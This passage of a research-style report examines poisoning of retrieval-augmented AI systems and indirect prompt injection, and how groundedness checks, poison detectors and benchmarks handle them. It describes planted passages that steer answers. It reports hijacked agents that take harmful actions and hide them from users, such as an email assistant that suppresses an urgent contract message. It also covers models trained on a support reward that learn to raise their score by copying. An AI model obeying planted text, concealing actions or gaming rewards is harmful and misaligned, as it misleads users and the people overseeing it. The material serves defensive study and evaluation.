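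Each response was the attacker's answer, the correct answer or a refusal. Pereira and colleagues then used regression to estimate how much each choice shifted the result when the others stayed the same. The table gives these shifts in percentage points, which are differences between systems, not overall attack success rates.

| Change | Attacker's answer | Correct answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
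| Using gpt-oss-120b instead of Llama 4 Scout | +16.9 | −8.8 | −8.0 |
| Using a graph retriever instead of word matching | −14.3 | +6.5 | +7.8 |
| Using an embedding retriever instead of word matching | −7.3 | +9.8 | −2.5 |

The choice of language model had the largest effect on attack success. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave the attacker's answer more often than Meta's Llama 4 Scout, and about half of the increase came from questions that Llama would have declined to answer. The graph retriever, which follows links between related documents, stopped more attacks than the embedding retriever, but about half of that benefit came from extra refusals, and the embedding retriever led to more correct answers. For a parent with a feeding question, a refusal is safer than the attacker's answer of "six months", but much less useful than the correct answer of "twelve months".

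Word matching did poorly partly because each planted passage opened with a sentence containing the question, which a retriever that counts shared words ranks highly. An attacker who knew that a system used embeddings could tailor the passages to the embeddings instead, as Zou and colleagues did. The better retrievers also helped much more on MS-MARCO than on HotpotQA, and the interaction between dataset and retriever was the strongest in the analysis.

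Retrieving more passages doesn't by itself reduce the risk from planted text. Going from two passages to five raised the chance that the planted one was among them by 9.2 points, and with word matching it often raised attack success too. Extra passages help only if they contain the right answer, and Zhang and colleagues found that retrieving more made little difference on the original Natural Questions because most of the extra passages were irrelevant.

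Adding a second, clean copy of the same database lowered attack success by 4.4 points, presumably because the retriever had duplicates of correct passages to rank against the planted one. Poisoning the copy as well added 6.2 points, which more than cancelled the benefit. A second source therefore protects a system only if the attacker can't write to it, and two websites that both copy from Wikipedia don't meet that condition.

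Zhang and colleagues compared ten language models and found all of them vulnerable, though Anthropic's Claude resisted planted claims much better than the others. This resistance helps users, but when planted passages fill the context, a groundedness check will reject a larger number of correct answers from a model that resists better.

### Giving up a known answer

Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, measured how often false passages make a model abandon an answer it already knew. The study used 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Without passages, GPT-4o got 74 right and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B got 49. Yigit-Sert then gave both models three Wikipedia passages per question, replacing none, one, two or all of them with confident false passages that Llama had written. The prompt told the models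 to choose the most reliable information if the passages conflicted.

The table shows how often each model failed to give an answer that it had given correctly from memory.

| Passages | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Three from Wikipedia | 38% | 42% |
| One false, two from Wikipedia | 42% | 48% |
| Two false, one from Wikipedia | 46% | 58% |
| Three false | 57% | 56% |

GPT-4o lost 42 of its 74 known answers (57%) when given false passages, but it also lost 28 (38%) when all three passages came from Wikipedia. The false text therefore accounts for at most 19 of the 57 percentage points. Yigit-Sert suggests that the automatically chosen Wikipedia passages may have been incomplete or slightly off topic.

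GPT-4o's wrong answers were much more confident with three false passages than with three clean ones, though. Yigit-Sert rated each wrong answer by hand as hedged (0), neutral (1) or definite (2), and the average was 1.6 points higher with the false passages. Since the scale stops at 2, the average with clean passages was at most 0.4. Most of those errors must have been hedged, perhaps because the model wrote that the passages didn't settle the question. With false passages, the average was at least 1.6, so at least 26 of the 42 wrong answers must have been rated definite. The 19-point difference therefore understates how often false text turned a known answer into a confident error.

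When asked how many neurons the human brain contains, the model answered about 86 billion from memory. With two or three false passages, it answered 97 billion without hedging. A groundedness check would pass that answer because the figure appears in the passages, while a hedged answer contains little for the check to score. In other cases the model kept its correct answer. For example, it still placed the founding of Harvard University before Newton's laws of motion when all three passages were false.

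These results could be well off because they come from only one hundred questions and two older models, and the Llama figures don't rise steadily. But one false passage among three lowered GPT-4o's score by only four points more than clean text did. That is consistent with the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, in which attacks worked best when there was little correct text alongside the planted passages.

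### Obeying planted instructions

In 2023, Greshake and colleagues showed with the Bing chatbot that a model could follow instructions in a web page it was reading. This proof of concept influenced work on both poisoning and injection attacks. *RevPRAG* (2024), a study on detecting poisoned answers, cites it for the idea that an attacker can put a little malicious text on a website and wait for a RAG system to retrieve it.

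Since then, language models have become agents that read email, edit code and operate websites for their users, so a planted instruction can now trigger an action. The largest measurement of this comes from a competition run by the security company Gray Swan with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models in 41 scenarios. Each scenario gave the agent an ordinary task, and gave the participant a place to insert text and a harmful action to bring about. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no hint of what had happened.

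Attacks succeeded at least once against each of the 13 models. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and was about 3% overall. In one scenario, the user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a marketing message contained the attacker's text. The assistant marked an email about a contract deadline as read, left it out of its summary and presented the rest as normal.

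These rates are hard to translate into everyday risk. Dziemian and colleagues regard them as an upper limit for attacks of this kind, because participants could read the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages real attackers seldom have. But the 272,000 attempts include every failed draft. Participants could watch the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and about 13% of the 67,634 attacks they submitted succeeded. The 13% rate better represents a patient attacker who can rehearse.

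Attacks also carry over between models. Gray Swan reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Those that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the others 44% to 81% of the time, according to *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026). Attacks that worked on weaker models seldom worked on stronger ones. An attacker who doesn't know which model a company uses would therefore do best to develop attacks against the most resistant one.

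Developers' own tests of 2026 models show some improvement, but results vary widely between settings. VentureBeat's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from the document Anthropic published with the model in February. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, that figure would have passed 99% after about 24 attempts. The slower rise suggests that attempts succeeded easily in some test cases and almost never in others.

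The Decoder reports that attacks on Anthropic's later Opus 5 had a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts on a Gray Swan test, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8, and that none succeeded in 129 browser scenarios run in Anthropic's own software. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an external test of indirect prompt injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives attack success rates of 2.94% to 3.77% for three GPT-5.6 models in OpenAI's August results. When the same automated attacker posed as the user instead of hiding its instructions in a document, it succeeded against one of those models only about 0.05% of the time. The companies used different scenarios and attackers, so their results can't be used to rank them.

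The low rates come from a competition that asked agents to do something plainly harmful and hide it, so they aren't good evidence that planted instructions are a much smaller problem for RAG than planted claims. Telling a model to give a particular wrong answer is a much milder request, and in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues it worked on GPT-4o-mini for 94% of the original Natural Questions targets, compared with 62% for PoisonedRAG. Newer models may well ignore such orders more often. In Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants*, one of twelve consumer assistants obeyed hidden text on a page and three warned the user about it. But training a model to ignore orders in documents doesn't teach it which factual statements in them are false.

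### How a check would score each outcome

These experiments counted wrong answers and harmful actions but did not score the outputs for groundedness. The verdicts below are therefore deductions from how the checks work, and they assume that no clean passage contradicts the answer.

| Outcome | Example | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The model repeats a planted claim | "Babies can eat honey from six months" | Passes |
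| The model copies planted wording on command | A false contact address for a poison helpline | Passes |
| The model obeys an order by writing something found in no passage | Praise for the honey seller in the model's own words | Fails a check for support, passes a check for contradiction |
| The model leaves something out on command | An email summary without the urgent message | Passes |
| The model refuses on command | "I don't know" | Depends on how the check treats an answer without claims |
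| The model takes an action through a tool | Marking an email as read | Outside the check |

Suppose the honey seller's page gives a false email address for a poison helpline, with an instruction to include it in every answer. If the model obeys, the address passes the groundedness check because it matches the one on the page. The check cannot detect that the model included the address because of an instruction. A clean passage with the helpline's real address might cause the answer to fail, but the retriever is unlikely to return one for a question about feeding babies.

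If the planted text orders the model to reply "six months", the answer is less certain to pass the groundedness check unless the attacker also plants the claim itself. A judge that looks for matching words would accept the answer, but one that checks whether the page states the claim as fact should reject it.

A groundedness check has the best chance of catching an attack when the model adds claims that are not in the retrieved text. Suppose a retrieved page contains an instruction to recommend a seller, and the model writes that paediatricians trust the brand. No passage supports that claim, so a check that requires support should flag it, though DeepEval's default setting would not. A long answer could still pass because its other claims are supported.

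Omissions are harder to catch because a groundedness check scores only the claims that appear in an answer. In the competition's email scenario, every line of the summary could match a real message even if the summary left out the contract deadline. The user could then lose the contract.

When an attack makes an agent misuse a tool, the groundedness check receives only the agent's final reply, but the harm lies in a command the agent sent to an email program or a code repository. The competition used software to inspect the commands and a language model to read the reply for signs of the attack. An operator who wants to catch such attacks also has to inspect the commands, because the reply looks normal if the attacker succeeds in hiding the action.

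## Tests of groundedness checks and related detectors on poisoned documents

The conclusions so far were deduced from definitions and manuals. A few researchers have tested checks on poisoned documents. Their results mostly agree with these conclusions, and in one test the check assigned higher confidence to wrong answers that cited planted text than to correct answers. But these tests used open models, not the commercial services described in the manuals.

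### A citation check on building regulations

SecureLayer7, a security-testing company, recommends having a program compare each claim with the passage the model cites for it, and says this catches "a large fraction of knowledge-corruption attacks". Yingyan He's master's thesis, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (2026), tested nearly the same check and found otherwise. The system built for the thesis answered questions about UK building regulations, such as the minimum width of an escape stair. A small NLI model compared the answer's sentences with the evidence they cited, and the system withheld the answer if the model couldn't confirm it.

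The test in the thesis had 150 questions, and planted documents targeted 72 of them. The system answered each question three times with the check off and three times with it on.

| | Check off | Check on |
|---|---|---|
| Answers released to the 72 poisoned questions | 216 of 216 | 60 of 216 |
| Fully correct | 91 (42% of those released) | 10 (17%) |
| Gave the attacker's value in place of the right one | 34 (16%) | 10 (17%) |
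| Clean questions answered correctly | 70 of 78 | 12 of 78 |

The remaining answers were incomplete or wrong in some other way. The check cut the attacker's answers from 34 to 10, but it also cut correct answers from 91 to 10. The odds that a released answer was not fully correct rose from about 1.4:1 to 5:1, a factor of 3.6. In the made-up example of fifty answers from a poisoned context, the factor was 4.75. The two settings ran separately, so the check did not judge exactly the same 216 answers, but the direction of the change is clear.

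When planted passages could reach the model, 115 wrong answers passed the check, and 110 of them cited a planted passage. The check's average confidence in those answers was 0.74, compared with 0.64 for correct answers. Its AUC was 0.21, so a wrong answer that passed would score higher than a correct one about four times in five. A stricter pass mark would therefore tend to remove correct answers first, as the AWS manual also suggested. Among passed answers that cited no planted passage, the AUC was 0.81, so the same NLI model could help separate right answers from wrong ones when the evidence was sound.

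This check performed poorly even without an attack, withholding 73% of answers to clean questions when all of the thesis's defences were on. In the main experiment, it never found a contradiction and withheld answers only because it couldn't confirm them. Many questions ask for several values from one table, which may be hard for a small NLI model to match with a sentence. After a correction to how the check combined its verdicts, the number of correct answers to poisoned questions fell further, from 10 to 1. A better check would pass more answers, both right and wrong, so the 72% refusal rate shouldn't be generalised. The finding about confidence is more likely to hold for other checks, because the planted passages entail the wrong answers.

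The thesis also tested planted text designed to satisfy the check by placing the false claim next to a sentence that supported it. With only the check running, 17 of 213 answers got through, compared with 5 for ordinary planted text. But 18 got through when the planted text was designed to evade a different defence, which was switched off. These results therefore provide no evidence that an attacker gains anything by tailoring text to the check.

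### A support score inside a larger score

A support check might still be useful alongside other signals. In *Trustworthy RAG*, Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026) combined one with a poison detector and tested each part. They asked Llama 3.3 70B 50 questions from TruthfulQA using clean documents, then asked the same questions after altering 30% of the documents. Each document was a question followed by its best answer, and the model received five documents at a time. About 15 of the 100 samples were poisoned, so a system that trusted every sample would be right about 85% of the time. A detector has to beat that to be useful.

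The combined score, which the paper calls the Trust Index, is

T = 0.4F + 0.35C + 0.25(1 − P)

F is a general NLI model's score for how strongly the retrieved documents entail the answer. C measures how well the documents agree with one another. P is the estimated probability of poisoning, based on signs such as orders to override instructions, strange formatting and documents that contradict themselves. All three run from 0 to 1, and the system flags a sample when T is below 0.5.

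F counts only entailment. Giri and colleagues couldn't use contradictions to lower F because the NLI model gave unrelated text a contradiction score of about 0.99, as high as it gave real contradictions. F is therefore close to a rule that passes an answer if at least one passage supports it.

With these weights, even certain poisoning can lower T by only 0.25. In the paper's example, P is 0.9 but T is still 0.59, which passes. The poison term contributes just 0.025 of that, and support and agreement contribute the other 0.565. To stop them from hiding the warning, the system multiplies T by a penalty whenever P is above 0.7:

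d = 1 − 0.4 × (P − 0.7) / 0.3

When P is 0.9, d is 0.733. Multiplying 0.59 by 0.733 gives 0.43, so the system now flags the sample.

The percentages in the paper correspond to these counts for a mixture of four attacks:

| Signals used | Poisoned samples caught, of 15 | False alarms, of 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Support alone | 0 | 1 |
| Poison detector alone | 8 (53%) | 2 |
| Support and agreement | 2 (13%) | 3 |
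| All three, without the penalty | 2 (13%) | 0 |
| All three, with the penalty | 6 (40%) | 0 |

The support score caught none of the 15 poisoned samples, and its only alarm was false. The poison detector caught eight on its own, with two false alarms, while the full score that includes it caught six. Giri and colleagues chose to give up some detections to avoid false alarms. With so few poisoned samples, the difference between eight and six could easily be chance, but the difference between zero and eight is harder to attribute to chance.

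The full score also depended heavily on the type of attack. Giri and colleagues tested each type separately on TruthfulQA and on an assistant that uses 40 security rules to advise programmers. The honey examples are only illustrations.

| Attack | What it might do to a page about honey | Caught on TruthfulQA, of 15 | Caught on security rules, of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add an instruction | Tell the model to answer "six months" | 15 | 12 |
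| Add a contradiction | Call the twelve-month rule a myth | 8 | 0 |
| Add a misleading qualifier | Limit the rule to "some babies" | 3 | 0 |
| Swap a name or number | Change "twelve" to "six" | 0 | 7 |

P averaged about 0.99 for samples with an added instruction, which contains telltale phrases, but only 0.32 for samples with a changed number, which leaves the sentence looking normal. If the answer repeats the changed number and the document fully supports it, F is 1 and T is at least 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.68 = 0.57, even if the documents disagree completely. The support score alone can therefore push a poisoned answer over the pass mark.

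The system caught seven swaps among the security rules, but it also wrongly flagged 17 of the 68 clean samples. On FEVER, a dataset of claims for fact-checking, the full score was right only 73% of the time, 12 percentage points worse than trusting everything. When a different model, Qwen 3.5 35B, wrote the answers, it often hedged or opened with phrases like "Based on the provided context", which lowered F, and the system wrongly flagged 21 to 23 of its 85 clean samples. A model that carefully reports a disagreement between sources could lose points the same way.

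This study counted a sample as poisoned if the document that belonged to the question had been altered. The label doesn't show whether the retriever returned that document or whether the answer repeated the false claim. The document was probably among the five retrieved in most cases, since it opened with the question. But Llama may still have answered correctly in some of the 15 samples, and passing those answers would have been correct. The zero therefore shows that the support score didn't detect poisoned documents, but it doesn't establish that the score passed 15 false answers. The building-regulations thesis is better evidence on whether false answers pass, since it recorded which answers were wrong and what they cited.

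### Poison makes answers more consistent

Some detectors treat a model's uncertainty as a sign of a made-up answer, instead of comparing the answer with documents. They measure uncertainty by asking the model the same question several times or by reading the probabilities it assigned to its own words. A model that invents a date will often invent a different one the next time, but if a planted page supplies the date, the model can copy it every time.

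Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on questions that require facts from several documents. The model received either five Wikipedia documents or three Wikipedia documents and two planted ones, and answered each question ten times. With planted documents, the average probability of each generated token was higher and the ten answers were more alike. A detector that uses low token probability or disagreement among answers as a sign of error would therefore rate the poisoned answers as more reliable than the clean ones.

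Other ways of measuring confidence give similar results. In a separate run of the building-regulations system, the model rated its confidence in its own answers from 1 to 5. It gave a 5 to 134 answers to poisoned questions, and only about 16 of them were correct. Users can't rely on a hesitant tone to warn them either. In Yigit-Sert's experiment, false passages made Llama's wrong answers more definite, by 1.59 points on the scale from 0 to 2 when all three passages were false and by 0.87 when one was. For GPT-4o, a single false passage added 1.17 points.

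Ren and colleagues looked for a better signal in the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the prompt affects the next word. They added up the attention paid to each document, adjusted for its length, and converted the totals into shares w that sum to 1. The entropy of those shares,

H = −Σ w log w,

is high when attention is spread evenly and low when one document dominates. With five documents and equal shares, H is 1.61. If one document gets 80% and the others 5% each, H falls to 0.78. Attention was more concentrated when planted documents were present, and the planted documents received more of it.

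Their detector, D-SCAN, is a simple classifier trained on measures like this. Its AUC was between 0.83 and 0.93 on three datasets, compared with 0.66 to 0.84 for three existing detectors. The team also asked ordinary language models whether the context was poisoned, and bigger models were not better at this. On one dataset, Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.85 and Qwen3 30B scored 0.57.

D-SCAN also detected attacks that had failed to change the answer, so it responds to planted text rather than to false answers. That would be useful to an operator who wants to find and remove a bad page. But all the planted text came from the *PoisonedRAG* method, and the clean questions needed several documents, which spreads attention out. A question like the one about honey needs only one good page, so a model might concentrate as strongly on the hospital's page as on the honey seller's. The experiments don't show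 whether D-SCAN would raise a false alarm in that case. D-SCAN also needs access to the model's attention weights, which users of a commercial model normally don't have.

### When the answer wanders off

One result seems to point the other way. *Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) planted text meant to make a RAG system produce nonsense, and used LettuceDetect to judge the answers. *LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) describes this detector as a small model that reads the context, question and answer and marks the unsupported words. The detector found hallucinations in 6% of answers from Qwen3 8B and 2% from Llama 3 8B without poison, and in 98% and 95% with it.

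Unlike most poisoning attacks, the one in this test succeeded if the answer left out the correct information and contained hallucinated material. In one example, a user asked how to fold a quilt and got an answer about something else. A detector has a good chance of noticing that, but an attacker who wants a parent to believe "six months" needs an answer that is on topic and supported by the planted page.

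How to interpret the 98% also depends on which text LettuceDetect checked the answers against. If it used clean passages, it would flag planted claims because those passages don't contain them, and the result would be weak evidence about a check that reads whatever the retriever returns. If the reference included the planted text, the answers must have strayed from that text too. In both cases, the result shows that a detector can catch poison that causes irrelevant answers, but not that it can catch a false claim that the retrieved text supports.

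### How accurate the detectors are without poison

Detectors make many mistakes even on clean documents. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, tested several on questions with retrieved text. They scored each detector by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged answers that were unfaithful) with recall (the share of unfaithful answers that were flagged) and has a maximum of 1. Every detector scored below 0.7 on errors that models had made naturally. The best result on the team's own dataset, 0.69, came from asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge the answers. About 40% of the answers it flagged were faithful, and it missed 18% of the unfaithful ones. Its F1 was 0.71 when the context was under 1,000 characters and 0.62 when the context was over 5,000.

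Artificial errors were much easier to detect than natural ones. A fine-tuned detector scored 0.996 on a dataset of deliberately wrong answers written by a model, but only 0.66 on the team's natural errors. A test of poisoned answers should therefore use what a system writes after reading planted text, rather than false answers composed for the test.

On RAGTruth, a widely used set of answers that people labelled for unsupported statements, Kovács and Recski report F1 scores of 0.79 for LettuceDetect, 0.60 for a groundedness score from the evaluation tool TruLens and 0.52 for Ragas' faithfulness score. LettuceDetect was trained on other examples from the same dataset, which probably helped. Shelf, which sells knowledge-management software, tested Microsoft's groundedness service on ordinary hallucinations. The service caught 35% of them, and 73% of its flags were correct. Shelf's blog is a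 weak source, and Microsoft may have improved the service since, but the test shows that outsiders can measure a commercial check.

Many of these detectors use older models, and newer models may be better at judging whether a passage supports a claim. That could let more poisoned answers through. In the building-regulations test, some poisoned answers didn't reach users because the check rejected them by accident, and a more accurate check would do this less often.

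Text that should have no bearing on a judge's verdict can also change it. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) studied five models used as safety guardrails, which decide whether a request or an answer is harmful. For 6,795 harmful requests, they compared each guardrail's verdicts with and without five harmless Wikipedia passages in the prompt. The passages flipped an average of 10.9% of verdicts on requests and 8.4% of verdicts on answers. Of the flips on requests, 72% turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, as did 64% of a hand-checked sample of 150 flips on answers.

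A single retrieved passage was enough to cause many of the flips in the guardrails' judgements. Telling the guardrails to ignore the documents reduced flips in several cases but didn't eliminate them. The tests covered judgements about safety, not groundedness, and none of the passages was planted. Unlike a safety guardrail, a groundedness check has to read the retrieved documents, so it is worth testing whether planted text can sway it in other ways than by supporting the answer.

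### The missing experiment

No one appears to have published a test of a commercial groundedness check on a poisoned collection. Researchers could run one without inside access by building a RAG system, poisoning its documents and sending the resulting answers to the services from Microsoft and AWS.

The questions should cover facts that most models can state without a source, such as the capital of Japan, and facts that they can't, such as the opening hours of an invented clinic. Comparing results on the two kinds of question would show whether the judge relies on facts learned in training. Some planted texts should contain a false claim, some an instruction to give a false answer, and some both.

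Researchers would then need to record what the retriever returned. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) uses a simple method, recording for each question whether the top ten results include any planted text and whether they include true evidence. This sorts the questions into four groups: those whose results include both, only planted text, only true evidence, or neither. The rules in the product manuals predict different verdicts for these groups, so an overall pass rate would hide the differences between them.

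The next step is to label whether the answer endorses the planted claim, which the Trust Index study doesn't do. Searching for the attacker's words isn't enough, as an example from He's thesis shows. A planted notice announced a fictitious 2026 amendment that changed the width of certain escape stairs from 800 mm to 900 mm. A typical answer gave 800 mm as the 2019 figure and 900 mm as the current one. The scoring rule marked many such answers correct because they contained the correct figure, 800 mm, although a builder would have used 900 mm.

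*Cordon-MAS* (2026) uses a language model to label each answer as endorsing the attacker's claim, rejecting it or leaving the matter unclear. This labeling would handle the stair example. But the paper counts "I don't know" as a rejection, so a test of groundedness checks should label refusals separately. A person should verify a sample of the labels.

The commercial check would score each answer twice, once against the passages the retriever returned and once with the planted passages replaced by the clean ones they had pushed out. The difference would show how much the planted text raised or lowered the answer's score. The main result would be two pass rates for each group, one for answers that endorse the false claim and one for correct answers. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the change in odds, as in the example of fifty answers. Researchers could also count how many true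 answers Microsoft's correction feature rewrites into planted ones.

The sample has to be much larger than 15. Giri and colleagues caught none of 15 swaps, which is still compatible with a true detection rate of up to 20%. With 200 answers of each kind in each group, the margin of error on a pass rate would be at most about seven percentage points.

If commercial groundedness checks work as defined, they should pass false answers supported only by planted text about as often as true answers supported by clean text, whether the fact is famous or obscure. If they pass false answers about famous facts much less often, the judge model is probably using its own knowledge despite its instructions. That would protect users from false answers about well-known facts, such as the capital of Japan, but not about obscure ones, such as a clinic's opening hours.

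## Benchmarks and training rewards that score faithfulness to false text

How developers test and train a model partly determines whether it follows a false passage or its own knowledge. Some benchmarks give points for the answer in the false passage, and some training methods reinforce it. Other researchers count that answer as an error.

### A science test with invented evidence

*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) contains about 4,900 questions with deliberately flawed contexts. In 2,400 of them, the context lacks the answer, and the model should reply "unknown". In another 1,500, the documents disagree, and the model should reply "conflict". The last 1,000 have counterfactual contexts that support a false answer, and the model is marked correct for giving that answer.

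The counterfactual questions come from ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. For each one, a language model wrote several paragraphs of invented evidence for a wrong option. One question is why a tree branch floats on water. The passage describes iron-like compounds in wood and shipbuilders who used magnetised timber, so a model scores for answering "Wood is magnetic" and gets nothing for "Wood is buoyant". The instruction in the prompt was to give the exact answer, "using only the information provided in the context".

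In 2024, Ming and colleagues tested 18 models on science questions paired with false passages, and gave credit for the passage's answer. A model that always gave the scientifically correct answer would score zero. GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the questions correctly without a passage, but gave the false passage's answer only 47.5% of the time. People who tried a sample of the task found the passage's answer 95% of the time. Ming and colleagues treat GPT-4o's shortfall as a failure of faithfulness, but someone who wanted true answers would prefer an even lower score.

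Ming and colleagues argue that earlier benchmarks often mixed up faithfulness and factual accuracy. When a passage is true, a correct answer doesn't show whether the model read it or remembered the fact. When the passage is false, reading and remembering lead to different answers. They also argue that models have to stick to their documents in personalised applications and in medicine, finance and law, where unsupported answers can do harm and reduce users' trust. That makes sense when a lawyer asks what a contract requires. But the team also says the false passages simulate real retrieval, which can return fabricated pages, and it is harder to justify giving a model a point for repeating a fabrication in that setting.

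Under the rules for conflicting and counterfactual contexts, an attacker who controls some of the text can change the expected reply. If the retriever returns both the hospital's page and the honey seller's, the expected reply is "conflict", but if the attacker pushes the hospital's page out of the context, it becomes "six months". Asking models to look for conflicts also lowered accuracy on questions with sound passages, from 90% to 85% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 85% to 83% for GPT-4o.

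### Newer models and other ways to keep score

Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.6 27B, on FaithEval questions. They kept only questions that every model answered correctly from memory. They also used an older benchmark and their own false documents, which were based on advanced exam questions in health, economics and psychology. The models adopted the false answer in most cases on every dataset except FaithEval. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept the correct answer most often.

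Luo and colleagues conclude that blatant falsehoods, such as the claim that wood is magnetic, are easy to resist. FaithEval therefore probably understates how often a 2026 model would repeat a plausible planted claim. These results can't directly replace GPT-4o's 47.5%, because the prompt was different and asked for a short justification before the answer.

Some evaluators use only part of FaithEval. *Thomson* (2026), which covers a model for legal work, includes the questions with missing answers and those with conflicting documents, but leaves out the counterfactual ones. The included questions test whether a model declines to guess and reports contradictions. Both are useful to a lawyer whether or not the documents are true.

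Other benchmarks still give points for following altered passages. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested 39 open models by pairing each question with one passage that contains the answer and one that doesn't. With original facts, Google's Gemma 4 31B correctly chose when to answer and when to decline on 76% of the pairs, and on 71% it also gave the expected answer. With altered facts, the figures were 70% and 35%. So on about a third of the altered pairs, the model correctly chose when to answer but didn't give the passage's answer. It probably gave the true answer in many of those cases.

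The same benchmark measures "internal knowledge leakage", the share of questions that a model answers correctly when the passage lacks the answer. If the only page retrieved was about the sugar content of honey, the reply "twelve months" would count as leakage.

*To Trust or Not to Trust?* (2024) defines a rival standard, situated faithfulness, which requires a correct answer whether the context is right or wrong. Its score is

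SF = (Acc_t + Acc_f) / 2

where Acc_t is the model's accuracy with true contexts and Acc_f its accuracy with false ones. Suppose a model knows 80% of the answers from memory. If it follows every passage, it scores (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. If it ignores every passage, it scores 0.8. The best possible score is 0.9, for a model that follows all the true passages and falls back on memory for all the false ones. On FaithEval's counterfactual questions, the model that follows everything would get 100%, and the one with the best SF score would get at most 20%.

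*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) also scores against the true answer, even when the prompt gives the passage priority. It includes a true passage, a false passage and an uninformative one for each of 3,629 questions about news events. About half the events happened before the models' training data ended. On these, GPT-5.1 gave the false passage's answer 42.7% of the time when the prompt let it weigh the passage against its own knowledge. This rose to 74.8% when the prompt told it to check the passage's reliability and then either answer from the passage or decline.

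The second prompt also cut GPT-5.1's accuracy with true passages from 92.3% to 62.5%, almost entirely because the model declined to answer. On one question, about a caucus that two members of the US Congress tried to form in 2021, OpenAI's o4-mini declined to answer from the true passage, which named the America First Caucus, but accepted the false one, which named the Freedom First Caucus. It had answered correctly both times under the first prompt.

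A third prompt warned that passages might mislead and gave priority to the model's knowledge. It restored 82.5% to 98.9% of the correct answers lost under the second prompt, depending on the model, and accuracy with true passages changed by less than one point. But the models knew too little about events after their training to reject false passages about them. GPT-5.1 gave the false answer to 92.0% of questions about such events even under the first prompt.

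### Training on altered passages

Some researchers train models to do what FaithEval rewards. *Context-DPO* (2024) introduced ConFiQA, a set of questions with counterfactual passages, and used it in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. Here the preferred answer is the one that follows the passage. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) replaces a name in each passage of its training set and stores the replacement as the "faithful answer" for the model to learn.

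*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) explains why researchers would want to train a model on passages that contradict its memory. Fine-tuning on ordinary questions can teach a model to rely on memory and ignore what it retrieves. If the passage contradicts its memory, the model has to read the passage to get the expected answer. But in such training sets the memory is wrong by design, so the model never has to tell a reliable passage from an unreliable one.

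Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, trained models to copy from their passages after noticing that models that copied more made fewer unsupported statements. Their method needs only 365 questions, 241 of them from FaithEval. For each question, software generates six answers, filters them with groundedness checkers and other tests, and attaches the answer marked correct to the best copying response. In FaithEval's counterfactual questions, the false answer is marked correct.

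After this training, Llama 3 8B gave the false passage's answer to 92.8% of the counterfactual questions it hadn't seen, compared with 80.2% for a version trained with Context-DPO. That is an excellent score on FaithEval, although it would alarm anyone testing for RAG poisoning. The training also raised average accuracy with unaltered passages from 90.3% to 95.7%. Long and colleagues infer from the models' internal activity that the training mainly reduced the models' confidence in what they already knew. They warn in their ethics statement that copying can reproduce incorrect source material.

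Training can also discourage faithfulness to false text. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) describes a method that rewards correct answers. When a passage is misleading, the method teaches the model to return to the answer it would have given without the passage.

### How a reward for support becomes a reward for copying

Training can encourage repetition even if every passage is true. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) studies a reward equal to the share of an answer's sentences that a checker finds supported by the passages. The Ragas formula is similar but counts claims instead of sentences.

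Copied sentences rarely fail such a check. In a set of answers labelled by people, 1.9% of copied sentences had errors, compared with 12.2% of the sentences that models wrote themselves. If ρ is the share of sentences copied, and s_c and s_a are the support rates for copied and self-written sentences, the reward is

R = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

With the human labels, that gives R = 0.878 + 0.103ρ. An answer with no copied sentences would get an average reward of 0.878, and a fully copied one would get 0.981. The model can therefore raise its reward by copying more, without getting better at writing supported sentences.

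Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 9B on this reward with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that generates several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They also tried two common remedies, penalties for drifting from the original model and for copying. The table shows results on ASQA, a set of questions that need long answers. The last column is the share of expected short answers that appeared in the model's text.

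| Training | Reward | Words copied | Average length | Refusals | Expected answers included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 words | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Support reward | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 words | 0% | 27.6% |
| With drift penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 words | 14.7% | 41.8% |
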